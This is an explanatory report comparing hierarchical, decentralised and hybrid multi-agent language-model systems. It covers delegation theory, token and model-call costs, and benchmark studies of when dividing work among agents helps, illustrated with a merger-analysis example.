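# Hierarchical and decentralised multi-agent AI systems, and how delegation works in them

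## What the arrangements are and what delegation means

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that work on one job and exchange information along the way, or at least pool their results at the end. Researchers have studied such systems since the mid-1970s, at first under the name distributed artificial intelligence. The early programs followed explicit rules and exchanged messages in fixed formats. In newer systems, each agent runs on a large language model, and the messages are mostly ordinary prose. A system is hierarchical if one agent manages the others and assigns the work, and decentralised if the agents deal with one another as equals, though many systems combine the two arrangements.

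The choice between a hierarchical and a decentralised arrangement affects control, accountability and failure propagation. Control is the power of a person or an agent to direct, correct or stop another agent. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a result and answer for its consequences. Failure propagation is the spread of an error or breakdown from one agent into the work of others.

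### Agents, tools and the merger report

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model's output names an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks the next action. The actions are calls to tools, which are ordinary software such as a web search, a calculator or a database query.

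Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalise this loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. An agent's history *h* initially contains only the task. A decision function π (in practice the language model) maps the history to an action, α = π(*h*). The environment returns an observation *o*, the program appends the pair (α, *o*) to the history, and the cycle repeats. Saying that an agent "decides" something means only that it selects its next action in this way.

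A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once, where a token is about the size of a short word or part of a word. When the history outgrows the window, some of it has to be left out. The software that Kim and colleagues used simply cut the history. A second agent adds a second window, which is one attraction of having several agents. The drawback is that one agent doesn't see what another has read unless it is sent a message, and the message is nearly always much shorter than what the other agent read.

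In the same study, researchers at Google and MIT examined the traces (the recorded sequences of messages, actions and results) of agents working on 50 finance questions, each worth roughly 15 to 30 minutes of an expert's time. The example they print illustrates this difference. A single agent searches the web for news of a merger on its first turn, then goes to EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database of company filings, on its second. It spends turns three to seven following leads one after another, and its research is not broad enough. In a group with a manager, one agent takes regulatory and other news, another takes the filings, and a third takes the effects on operations. The manager, or orchestrator, then combines their findings.

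Kim and colleagues give only that outline, so an example may help. Suppose an analyst at an investment firm wants to know whether a planned merger of two retailers will go ahead, and what it would do to the combined business. The news reports that the competition authority wants the buyer to sell its warehouses, but most of the merger's expected savings come from sharing those warehouses. How the system handles that demand depends a good deal on how its agents are arranged.

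### The same job in four arrangements

The loosest arrangement is a set of independent parallel agents. A person or a short program starts three agents and gives each its own topic, or gives all three the whole question. The news agent reads the news, the filings agent works through EDGAR, and the operations agent estimates savings, but they cannot send each other anything. Each stops when its model marks its own task as complete or when it reaches its limit of turns. The three texts then go to an aggregator. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joins the texts end to end without comparing them or taking a vote. They chose this design so that any gain could come only from the parallel work. The job ends when the last text arrives, and nobody judges whether the report is good enough to send. The analyst may well receive a report that contradicts itself, with the forced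 sale of the warehouses on page two and the savings from sharing them on page nine.

In a hierarchical arrangement, the analyst's request goes only to the orchestrator, which splits it and sends each subagent an assignment. The orchestrator may pick the subagent for a task itself or, as under the much older Contract Net Protocol, announce the task and take bids. Each subagent works in its own context window and sends back a condensed result. The orchestrator compares the results, can override them, and can order another round. In the experiments, it had three subagents and at most five rounds, and each subagent had three turns of its loop per round. Each subagent decides when its own part is done, and the orchestrator decides when the report is done, but work ends at the cap on rounds that the builders set in advance, whatever the agents decide.

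The news about the warehouses now reaches the orchestrator only if the news agent includes it in its summary. The orchestrator must then recognise that the item bears on the savings estimate and send it to the operations agent with an instruction to redo the estimate. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same weak point in automated code review. A security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that matters to the subagent assessing the architecture. The second subagent learns of the flaw only if the orchestrator makes the connection. According to the guide, important details often disappear after several such handoffs.

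In a decentralised arrangement, the request goes to all three agents, and each can write directly to the other two. Kim and colleagues ran this as three rounds of debate, with three turns per agent in each round, and each agent kept its own record of the discussion. After the first round, the operations agent reads about the warehouses directly from the agent that found the story, and can cut its estimate before the second round. The filings agent might object that, according to the latest annual report, the buyer only leases the warehouses and cannot sell them. No agent can order another to accept the point. The work ends when the agents agree or, if the rounds run out first, when a rule the builders chose beforehand, such as a majority vote, decides the answer. The number of possible conversations grows quickly as agents are added. Three peers form three pairs and ten peers form 45, while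 an orchestrator with ten subagents has ten channels to manage.

A hybrid keeps the orchestrator and adds some of those direct lines. The orchestrator assigns the three topics as before. During a limited phase of peer communication the news agent tells the operations agent about the warehouses, the operations agent revises its figure, and both report upwards. The orchestrator can still reject the revised figure, and it alone declares the report finished. Unless the builders copy it in on the exchange, though, it may see a lower number and have no idea why the number fell. (The hybrid was also the most expensive of the four to run.)

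Hierarchies can have more than one layer. Suppose the filings agent has to read ten years of documents from two companies, far more than its context window holds. It can become an orchestrator itself, with one subagent for the buyer and one for the target. This creates a delegation chain, in which the analyst delegates to an orchestrator, the orchestrator to the filings agent, and the filings agent to the subagent for the target. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a framework for such systems, links these chains to how coarse the original request is, because a coarse request often forces whoever receives it to split it further.

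In a layered system, each agent judges whether the work one level below it is complete, and the orchestrator at the top reads a summary of summaries. The usual reason for accepting this is the same as in human organisations, where one manager can effectively supervise only a limited number of people. Management scholars call that number the span of control, and Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to the ratio of orchestrators to workers. The right span in human organisations varies with the goal and the field, so one ratio probably won't suit all groups of agents. The hierarchy that Kim and colleagues tested had a single layer, so their experiments don't cover deeper ones.

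### Three meanings of "centralised"

Many papers call the one-layer hierarchy "centralised", which is confusing because the word can describe who talks to whom, who has authority over whom, or who owns the agents.

The formal definition in Kim and colleagues helps distinguish independent agents from a hierarchy. It describes a system by its agents, their environment, a communication topology and an orchestration policy. The topology lists who can send messages to whom. The policy covers how the system combines results, whether an orchestrator can override a subagent, whether memory carries over from round to round, and when the work stops. Independent agents and a hierarchy have almost the same topology, since in both every agent connects only to a central point. For independent agents, that point is an aggregator that joins their texts together, while in a hierarchy it is an orchestrator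 that assigns work, rejects results and ends the job. A diagram of the topology therefore doesn't show whether the central point controls the agents, which is what a supervisor most wants to know.

A system can centralise communication without centralising authority. In a message bus, one of the designs in Anthropic's guide, agents publish events and a router delivers each event to the agents that have subscribed to its topic. Everything passes through the router, and the whole system halts if it fails, but the router does not assign tasks and cannot reject work. In the hybrid, the orchestrator keeps authority while some messages bypass it.

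Ownership varies independently of both. If the investment firm runs three peers on its own servers, no agent manages the others and no hub relays their messages, but the firm can read every log and switch all three off. Suppose instead that the firm's orchestrator assigns the filings to an agent that a data vendor runs. Within the job this is an ordinary hierarchy, and the orchestrator can refuse the result. But it cannot read the context window of the vendor's agent or change that agent's standing instructions, and whether the vendor may pass the work on to somebody else depends on the contract. Tomašev and colleagues expect more delegation of this kind, between agents that act for different people and organisations and do not know each other's objectives.

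Which company made the underlying models is also a separate question from who owns the system. In one test, Kim and colleagues put subagents running OpenAI's GPT-5 under an orchestrator running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models came from competing companies, but one research team ran the whole system, so ownership was central in the sense used here.

Writers disagree about what "decentralised" means. Anthropic reserves the term for systems in which information flows without any intermediary, which excludes the message bus because it has a router. Someone who defines the term by authority would call the same message bus decentralised. Neither usage is wrong, but a claim that "centralised systems are safer" is hard to assess until its author says whether they mean centralised information flow or centralised authority.

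### What delegation adds to splitting a task

If the analyst divides the merger report into news, filings and operations, the analyst has only decomposed the task. Delegation begins when another party takes on one of those parts for the analyst.

In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued that one leading idea of what an agent is depends on the notions of a task and of acting "on behalf of" somebody, and therefore needs a theory of delegation. They analysed delegation along several dimensions, including how fully the delegator specifies the task, whether the recipient may delegate further, and who is responsible for checking.

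The basic definition of delegation appears in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999). An agent A delegates to an agent B when A needs or wants an action of B's and includes that action in its own plan. A always delegates an action together with its intended result, because a request for an action implies its result, and a request for a result implies at least one action that leads to it, even if A doesn't know which.

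In practice, it matters a great deal how much of the pair A specifies. "Fetch the merger agreement from EDGAR and return the clause on termination" is close to what the two authors call closed delegation, where B only executes. "Find out whether the target could still walk away" is open delegation. B must find and choose a method as well as do the work, so it has more discretion. They add that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, since the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions.

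Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish weak delegation from strict delegation. In weak delegation, A relies on something that B is going to do anyway, and B may not know about it. In strict delegation, B knows that A is relying on it, accepts the task and commits to doing it. If the operations agent waits for the news agent's notes to appear in a shared file, the delegation is weak, and the news agent hasn't broken a commitment if it stops early. An orchestrator's explicit assignment looks like strict delegation.

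It may not fully be one. The theory describes agents in terms of beliefs, intentions and commitments, but an agent built on a language model has an instruction in its context window and a trained tendency to follow instructions, which may or may not amount to a commitment. Tomašev and colleagues worry that such an agent may be too compliant, and reluctant to challenge or refuse a request even when it should.

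A also chooses who checks the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four options: A can keep the check, leave it to B, give it to a third agent, or drop it. A can make this choice implicitly, as when an orchestrator pastes the savings estimate into the report without looking at it.

Tomašev and colleagues build on this older work and put more weight on what passes between the parties besides the task. In their account, delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. In the merger example, the orchestrator would give the filings agent authority by granting it access to EDGAR and a token budget to use there. It would also make the agent responsible for returning a complete set of the relevant documents. For accountability, somebody would keep a record good enough to trace a wrong figure to its source.

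Their full definition is of *intelligent* delegation, and it also requires clear roles, clarity of intent and some mechanism for establishing trust. They say that current systems mostly fall short of this standard and rely on rules of thumb or on simple parallel work. If the standard were applied strictly, much of what developers call delegation would only be splitting up a task and granting access rights. The concept is still useful if delegation more loosely means handing over a task together with some authority to act and some responsibility for the result. Accountability remains difficult because an agent cannot pay damages or lose its job, so a person or an organisation must ultimately be accountable for what a chain of agents does.

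### Calling a tool, delegating to a subagent, asking a peer

Those definitions distinguish three things that can look alike in a trace, where each appears as a request and a text response.

When the filings agent queries EDGAR, it chooses the tool and fills in every parameter. The database just runs the query, so if the query was badly chosen, the agent is at fault. When the orchestrator asks the filings agent whether the target can still walk away, it gives the agent a goal. The filings agent chooses its own searches, reads the results in its own context window and judges when it has enough. The orchestrator sees the answer but may see none of the steps, so if the answer is wrong, someone has to check whether the fault was in the assignment or in the filings agent's work.

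An agent that receives a request from a peer has the same freedom to choose its method, and it can also refuse. The operations agent can ask the filings agent for the lease terms on the warehouses, but it has no authority to make this the filings agent's first priority or to reject the reply and demand a better one. Tomašev and colleagues also count such exchanges as delegation, of a non-hierarchical kind, and note that it may run in both directions between peers.

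The lower boundary of what counts as delegation is less settled. Tomašev and colleagues normally exclude jobs simple enough for a software subroutine, yet they allow that an agent might delegate to a specialised machine-learning model with no real agency. Falcone and Castelfranchi draw the line lower still. For them, weak delegation exists only in the mind of the party that relies on the other, so the other party need not be a thinking agent, and even a database query could count. The narrower usage is probably better for someone setting up a system, because what the recipient may do and who checks it become pressing questions only once the recipient has choices to make. The boundary can be hard to see in software, since many developers list a subagent among the orchestrator's tools and the orchestrator calls it exactly as it calls a search engine.

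### Anthropic's five patterns

Developers often describe their systems by pattern rather than by arrangement. Anthropic's guide of 10 April 2026 names five patterns, based on what the company has seen teams build. The guide contains no measurements, so this report uses it only for its terms.

| Pattern | How the work moves | What ends it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-verifier | One agent drafts; another accepts the draft or returns it with feedback | Acceptance, or a cap on the number of attempts | A checking loop that fits inside any arrangement |
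| Orchestrator-subagent | A lead agent hands out bounded subtasks and combines the results | The lead agent completes the final output | Hierarchical, one layer |
| Agent teams | A coordinator starts long-lived workers, which take tasks from a shared queue | Workers signal completion and the coordinator collects the results | Hierarchical, with workers that run almost independently |
| Message bus | Agents publish events and a router delivers them to subscribers | No general rule; often the last stage of a pipeline acts | Central communication without central authority |
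| Shared state | Agents read from and write to one common store | A time limit, a lack of new findings, or the judgement of a designated agent | Decentralised |

The generator-verifier pattern fits the scheme least well. A verifier that checks every figure in the merger report against a filing can reject the draft, so it decides when the work is finished, but it doesn't assign tasks to other agents.

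Agent teams differ from orchestrator and subagents mainly in how long the workers last. A subagent handles one bounded task, returns its result and terminates, while a teammate keeps running across many assignments and becomes familiar with its area, which would suit a firm that follows the same two retailers all year. The guide is a little unclear about who chooses the work, since it describes teammates claiming tasks from the queue and, a few lines later, the coordinator assigning them. The difference matters for authority because it determines which agents decide who does what.

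With a message bus, the news agent would publish the warehouse story under a heading such as "competition", and the operations agent would receive it if it had subscribed to that heading. Neither agent needs information about the other, and events determine the order of the work instead of a plan. With shared state, the news agent writes the story into the common store, and the operations agent finds it there the next time it checks. Anthropic gives an example similar to the merger report, in which four agents examine academic literature, industry reports, patents and news, and each can immediately build on what the others have found. If the builders appoint one agent to declare that the store contains a sufficient answer, that agent has some authority, because it decides when the others stop, though not how they work.

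Builders often combine these patterns. In one combination that Anthropic calls common, an orchestrator runs the overall job, and agents use shared state for the part that needs close collaboration. For the merger report, an orchestrator would split the question, three agents would write to one file, and the orchestrator would then approve the result.

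## Deciding whether to divide the work

One agent costs less to run than a group and leaves a single trace to read when something goes wrong. For the merger report, the analyst could give one agent web search, EDGAR and a spreadsheet, and let it work through the news, the filings and the savings in turn. Splitting the job among three agents makes sense only if they can do something that one agent can't do or does badly, and the improvement is worth the extra cost.

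### What several agents can offer

The most obvious gain is space in the context window, since a model's answers can get worse as the window fills up. Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, nearly all irrelevant to the fault, which stay in the context for every later step. A subagent can instead do the lookup in its own window and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Anthropic recommends this when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them are irrelevant to the main job, and it is clear beforehand what to extract.

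The last condition is easy to overlook. An agent searching filings for the termination clause can discard everything else. If its assignment is to report "anything important", it may leave out a line about warehouse leases because nobody has told it yet that warehouses matter.

Several agents can also work at the same time. According to Anthropic, the main benefit is thoroughness, because parallel agents can search more material than one agent can within its context limits. Groups often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computation in total.

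Dividing the work can also help by giving each agent fewer tools. An agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. Anthropic describes a system with over 40 tools for customer records, marketing and messaging, in which a single agent confused similar operations. Giving each platform its own agent fixed these errors, but the orchestrator can then send a request to the wrong agent. The merger report needs only a few tools, so this reason hardly applies to it.

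The remaining benefit is a second opinion. A reviewing agent starts without the history that led the first agent to its answer, so it may notice what the first one missed. According to ZenML's summary of an account by the software company Cognition, the company's review agent catches an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), and 58% of them are severe. Those are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how many of the bugs the original agent would have caught by rereading its own work.

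### Counting the cost

Every agent in a group needs its own instructions and enough background to do its part, so the system processes some of the same text several times. The agents must also write and read messages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore counts a message of *m* tokens as about 2*m*, once for the sender and once for the receiver. If each agent in a chain uses *x* tokens on its own work, a chain with *L* handoffs uses about (*L* + 1)*x* + 2*mL* tokens.

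Suppose four agents work in a chain, each using 5,000 tokens for its work, and pass 500-token summaries from one to the next. The work takes 20,000 tokens and the three handoffs take 3,000, counting each summary once when it is written and once when it is read. If the summaries leave out too much, the builders can lengthen them to 5,000 tokens, but the handoffs then take 30,000 tokens, more than the work itself. Under a fixed token budget, longer messages preserve more information but leave tokens for fewer agents.

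Model calls give another rough measure. Kim and colleagues express the number of calls in terms of *n* agents, at most *k* steps per agent, *r* rounds led by an orchestrator and *d* rounds of debate. Their expressions describe how the number grows and leave the constants open. With every constant set to one, and with *n* = 3, *k* = 10 and *r* = *d* = 3, they give these totals:

| Arrangement | Expression | Calls |
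|---|---|---|
| Single agent | *k* | 10 |
| Independent parallel agents | *nk* + 1 | 31 |
| Hierarchy | *rnk* + *r* | 93 |
| Peers | *dnk* + 1 | 91 |

In the hierarchy, three subagents each take up to ten steps in each of three rounds, making up to 90 calls, and the orchestrator adds one call per round. The peers also make up to 90 calls, plus one to settle the final answer. Most of the increase over a single agent comes from repeating the rounds, since three agents working for one round need only about three times as many calls as one agent.

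These totals are unmeasured upper bounds, since an agent can stop before its tenth step. The hierarchies that Kim and colleagues measured averaged 27.7 turns, just under four times the single agent's 7.2. But the researchers had matched the total number of steps each system could take, so each agent in a group had a smaller allowance than an agent working alone. That ratio may not hold if a builder gives every subagent the full ten steps.

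Calls also differ in size, because the model rereads the agent's growing history at every step. If each step adds one unit of text, one agent that takes 30 steps reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 units. Three agents that each take 10 steps read 55 units apiece, or 165 in total. Considering only this rereading, dividing the work saves tokens.

In practice the saving usually disappears. Anthropic reports that groups use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks, and attributes the increase to duplicated context, coordination messages and handoff summaries. Comparing token use across different tasks can be misleading. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition for agents that manage industrial equipment. Its single-agent runs used about 121,000 tokens on average, nearly twice as many as multi-agent runs, because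 the single agents received most of the scenarios that consume the most tokens. The multi-agent scenarios still took the longest to finish, which a token count doesn't measure.

### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of dividing the work comes from Anthropic's research product, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). The system used a one-layer hierarchy to do open-ended research. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, it outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation.

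Anthropic also reported that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A group therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, although these are averages across whatever tasks people used each kind of system for. So we can't tell how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing the work and how much came from using more tokens. Newer models have since replaced both models used in the test, and subagents might add less to a model that can search for longer before losing track. The result is still relevant to the merger report because the tasks are alike, but the analyst can't use it to work out how large the gain would be today.

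### Comparisons at equal budgets

A fairer test gives both systems the same number of tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) used questions whose answers require several linked facts and fixed the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. A single agent could use the whole allowance, while five kinds of group had to split it. In the sequential group, for example, a planner broke the question into steps, a separate worker handled each step with its share of the tokens, and an aggregator wrote the answer. The tests covered four models and two sets of questions.

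With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the groups answered between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent reached 42.6% and the best group 42.3%. Some groups did clearly better than the single agent at 100 tokens, where the models hardly reasoned at all. Some also scored higher at larger budgets. On the harder question set, for example, two debating copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with 5,000 tokens, against 41.9% for the standard single agent. Tran and Kiela conclude that, except at the smallest budget, the single agent was either best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The title of their paper makes a stronger claim.

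The systems didn't have to use their full budgets. In one detailed comparison with a cap of 1,000 tokens for each system, the sequential group wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. Only theger group was correct on 72 questions, and only the single agent was correct on 124. The group explored more people and places and often drifted from the question. When only the single agent failed, it tended to have explored too little.

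Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a group produces from *C*. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a filing can't contain more information about the merger's prospects than the filing does. An ideal reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of *M*.

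The inequality needs two conditions that real systems may not meet. The single agent must have all the text that the messages are based on, but three agents that each fill a context window have read more than one agent could hold. The single agent must also use its context well. To test this second condition, Tran and Kiela corrupted the context. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent still outperformed the sequential group, but at 70% the group did better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent led throughout, though by a smaller margin. This test seems closest to the cluttered context in the order-lookup example, so clutter alone may be a weaker reason to divide the work than it first appears. However, the tests used text-only questions without tools, and a few irrelevant sentences add much less clutter than a hundred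 pages of filings.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single tool-using agent with a hierarchy built from the same model. They ran about 7,950 customer service conversations in which a model played a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. In the hierarchy, an orchestrator spoke to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules if the orchestrator asked.

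In the main experiment, the hierarchy could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. It still did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and it tied in the other. Yang and Shi also tested a strictly equal token budget with one model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) at two of the companies. The hierarchy scored 27.3 points lower than the single agent on telecoms tasks and 24.0 points lower on airline tasks, and it ran out of tokens in 98% of its conversations. With no limit, it matched the single agent on the telecoms tasks but used 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

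This result is weaker evidence against dividing the work than it looks, because the hierarchy's orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools. It sometimes ordered calls to tools that did not exist, and the database agent exactly followed only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record. When Yang and Shi gave the orchestrator the descriptions in a small trial, the database agent exactly followed 13 of 18 orders, but they did not repeat the full experiment. Some of the loss therefore came from a flaw in this hierarchy that a careful builder would probably have corrected.

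The policy advisor was meant to prevent wrongful changes to the database, but it had no measurable effect on them. The single agents made such a change in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the hierarchies in 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second opinion may need to be compulsory to help much. Yang and Shi cite work by Kang and colleagues (2026), in which a dedicated checker raised by 6 to 12 percentage points the share of airline tasks that an agent solved in all four attempts, though the comparison did not match the amount of computation.

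According to Yang and Shi's summary, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed groups of agents mostly performed worse than sampling one model five times and taking the most common answer. The groups cost up to ten times as much.

None of these comparisons covers broad research across more documents than fit in one agent's context, where Anthropic reported its large gain. Still, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to add agents. A builder who reports that a group beat a single agent should also report how the single agent performed with the group's total budget.

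### Folding subagents back into one agent

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for single agents before most of these measurements existed. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) advised most people against trying to build multi-agent systems, because of context more than cost. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of his post, a subagent that receives only a short message about its subtask lacks the decisions other agents made earlier, so it may misunderstand the subtask. Yan wanted agents to share full traces. He also thought that spreading decisions over several agents makes a system fragile.

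The merger report could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose the filings agent reports expected savings per year, while the operations agent reports a total over five years. Both choices are reasonable, and neither agent sees the other's. If the orchestrator receives the two figures without their definitions, it may compare them as though they measured the same thing. Sending full traces would reveal the mismatch, but the messages would then be as long as the work itself, which is the high-overhead case in the arithmetic above. Letting one agent make both estimates would be simpler.

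Yan (2026) narrowed the argument ten months later in *Multi-Agents*. He now accepts groups in which a single thread does all the writing and the extra agents contribute intelligence, such as reviews or advice, but he still objects to several agents writing in parallel. According to ZenML, Cognition now runs hierarchies of agents on week-long coding tasks, but still finds it hard to train models to delegate and to communicate with other agents.

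In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, Neubig draws on his experience building OpenHands, a framework for software-development agents, to defend using a single agent. Anthropic, which sells models that run in multi-agent systems, also describes teams that spent months on elaborate ones and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

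Developers can also now meet some needs within the main agent's loop that once justified a subagent, so a subagent that was useful with last year's model may only add overhead with this year's. If an agent has too many tools, a search function can load their descriptions only when needed, which Anthropic says can cut token use by up to 85%. If its history is too long, the program can compact it by replacing older parts with a summary. More capable orchestrators can increasingly judge a subagent's work without a separate checker.

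Yang and Shi ran a hierarchy's routine of planning and reviewing in a single agent with one context, under the same token limit as the hierarchy. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the single agent solved 36.0% of telecoms tasks and the hierarchy solved 12.0%. With GPT-5 nano, the single agent solved 27.3% of telecoms tasks and the hierarchy 19.3%, while both solved 45.3% of airline tasks. The single agent could see the tool descriptions, so the setups differed in more than the number of agents. Still, the results suggest that a builder who wants a plan and a review may not need extra agents to get them. A builder could test any existing group in a similar way, by giving one subagent's task and tools to the main agent, rerunning a set of past jobs, and restoring the subagent only if the results get worse.

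Yan's objection is strongest where agents make choices that must fit together, as when two of them edit the same program. It is weaker for subagents that mainly read. In an example from Anthropic, one agent reads about market trends in Asia and another about those in Europe. They make few choices that must fit together, so they can work at the same time without knowing what the other has found. Compaction isn't a full substitute for a separate context window, because it removes text after the main agent has already read it, while a subagent keeps that text out of the main agent's context from the start. Both methods rely on a summary, so both can lose a detail that turns out to matter.

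### Questions to ask about the merger report

Before building anything, the firm should check where a single agent falls short. It could run one on a few past mergers with known outcomes and read the traces. Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once one agent solves about 45% of such tasks, but how the agent fails is at least as informative as its score. If it misunderstands what counts as a saving, three agents with the same instructions will probably misunderstand it too. If it stops after reading two news articles and one annual report, adding agents to read more sources might help.

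The problem may have a simpler fix, such as telling the agent to check every filing since the merger was announced, or giving it more tokens. The firm could let it use as many as the proposed group would, for instance on a second pass that compares each figure in the draft with its source. If that draft is good enough, there is no reason to divide the work.

If the filings are too long for that, the next questions are how much an agent has to read for each part and how much of that the other parts need. Ten years of filings from two retailers contain an enormous amount of text but perhaps two pages of relevant facts, so a separate filings agent is easy to justify. The same applies to the news if the merger has attracted a lot of coverage. If there are only six articles, the main agent can read them itself.

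The operational effects are harder to separate, because the savings estimate depends on what the other two agents find. An operations agent that starts when the others do may finish before anyone learns that the competition authority wants the warehouses sold. If the firm has thousands of rows of data on shops and deliveries, a third agent is still worthwhile, but it should either start later or redo its estimate after the authority's position is known. If there is little operating data, the agent that writes the report should also estimate the savings. In either case, one agent should write the final text.

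Dividing the work also makes oversight harder for the firm. With one agent, a supervisor who finds a wrong figure has one trace to search and one process to stop. With an orchestrator and three subagents, the supervisor has to check the work of four agents, some of which may already have built on the mistake. Separate agents partly make up for this because they can have separate permissions. For example, the news agent reads pages that anyone could have written, and it doesn't need access to the firm's own files.

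The last consideration is whether the better report is worth the price. If a single-agent report costs $2 (an invented figure), Anthropic's range of 3 to 10 times the tokens implies roughly $6 to $20 for a group. That is negligible for a firm about to invest millions in one of the retailers. A firm that wants a short note on every merger announced worldwide each day would do better to start with one agent and send only the difficult cases to a group.

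## Choosing between a hierarchy, peers and a hybrid

Suppose the firm finds that one agent reads too little and decides to divide the merger report among three agents, covering news, filings and operations. It can put an orchestrator in charge of them, let them debate as peers, or combine the two. Kim and colleagues have probably made the most careful comparison of these arrangements so far. Their results reveal a good deal about which tasks suit a group, but surprisingly little about whether the group should have a manager.

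### How the experiment worked

Kim and colleagues combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements: a single agent, independent parallel agents, a hierarchy, peers and a hybrid. They tried every combination on four benchmarks, each a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the results. That makes 180 configurations, and two more benchmarks with eight models each bring the total to 260. (The detailed results for those two list a ninth model, which the published averages include, so the total may really be 270.)

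Within a benchmark, every arrangement received the same task instructions and tools, and the researchers didn't tune the prompts for any model. They also say that every arrangement had the same computing budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but other figures in the paper make this doubtful. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three peers could take 27 between them and the hierarchy's subagents 45. The single agent and the hierarchy also had almost the same average success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, yet the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, which implies that the hierarchy used roughly three times as many tokens. The groups therefore probably had more computation than the single agent, which may explain part of their gains but not their losses.

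### Results on six kinds of task

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for each kind of group. The peer and hybrid figures for Terminal-Bench are averages of the results for each model.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Hierarchy | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (50 financial research questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
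| BrowseComp-Plus (100 web research questions) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | small gain |
| WorkBench (100 office jobs, such as managing calendars and email) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (100 crafting tasks in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (20 software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (20 command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% |

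The changes are relative, so +80.8% on the finance questions means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. Averaged over all benchmarks and all four kinds of group, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, so adding agents has no general benefit. The last two rows are based on 20 tasks each, so their smaller differences mean little.

The finance row matters most for the merger report, but it doesn't show which structure is best. The hierarchy succeeded on 63.1% of the questions, the peers on 60.9% and the hybrid on 60.4%, and these results are too close to tell apart with only 50 questions. Independent agents, which did not communicate, scored 57% higher than a single agent. That is a gain of about 20 percentage points, compared with 28 for the hierarchy, so most of the benefit arose without coordination. Some of it may come from the marking, which used a list of points that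 a good answer should contain. Three reports joined end to end are likely to contain more of those points than one report.

On the web research questions, independent agents did much worse than a single agent. One possible reason is that each question has a single right answer. If three agents named three different companies, the aggregator had no way to choose between them. For a merger report, the analyst wants broad coverage but also one figure for the savings, so somebody has to settle on that figure.

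### Why finance gained and planning lost

In one PlanCraft task, the agent has to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent does this in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into a two-by-three grid and crafting the wall. The hierarchy split the task between three subagents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one call and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting subagent had anything useful to do. The other two just added messages that the system had to write and read.

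The finance questions went better because one agent can read a company's filings without waiting for another to finish reading the news, as in the merger example.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and finance (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same. They suggest that groups start to lose above about 0.40, but finance is just above that point and had the largest gains. The score is also partly circular, because it includes how much performance fell when groups attempted the benchmark, which a builder can't know before trying a group. It is more useful to ask whether one part of the job has to wait for the result of another.

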